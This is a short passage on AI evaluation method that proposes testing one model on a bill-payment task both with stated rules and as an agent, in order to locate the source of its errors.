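Comparing one model's results across tasks would reveal more than ranking models. For the bill payments, a tester could give the model the same bills and receipts, state every rule and ask which bills are still unpaid. If the model repeatedly picks the wrong bills, and picks the same ones when it works as an agent, the simple task predicts the practical failure. If it answers correctly every time when the rules are stated, its mistakes as an agent come from not recognising what the job requires. The tester could then give the agent a program that matches bills to receipts and see whether the wrong payments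 stop.
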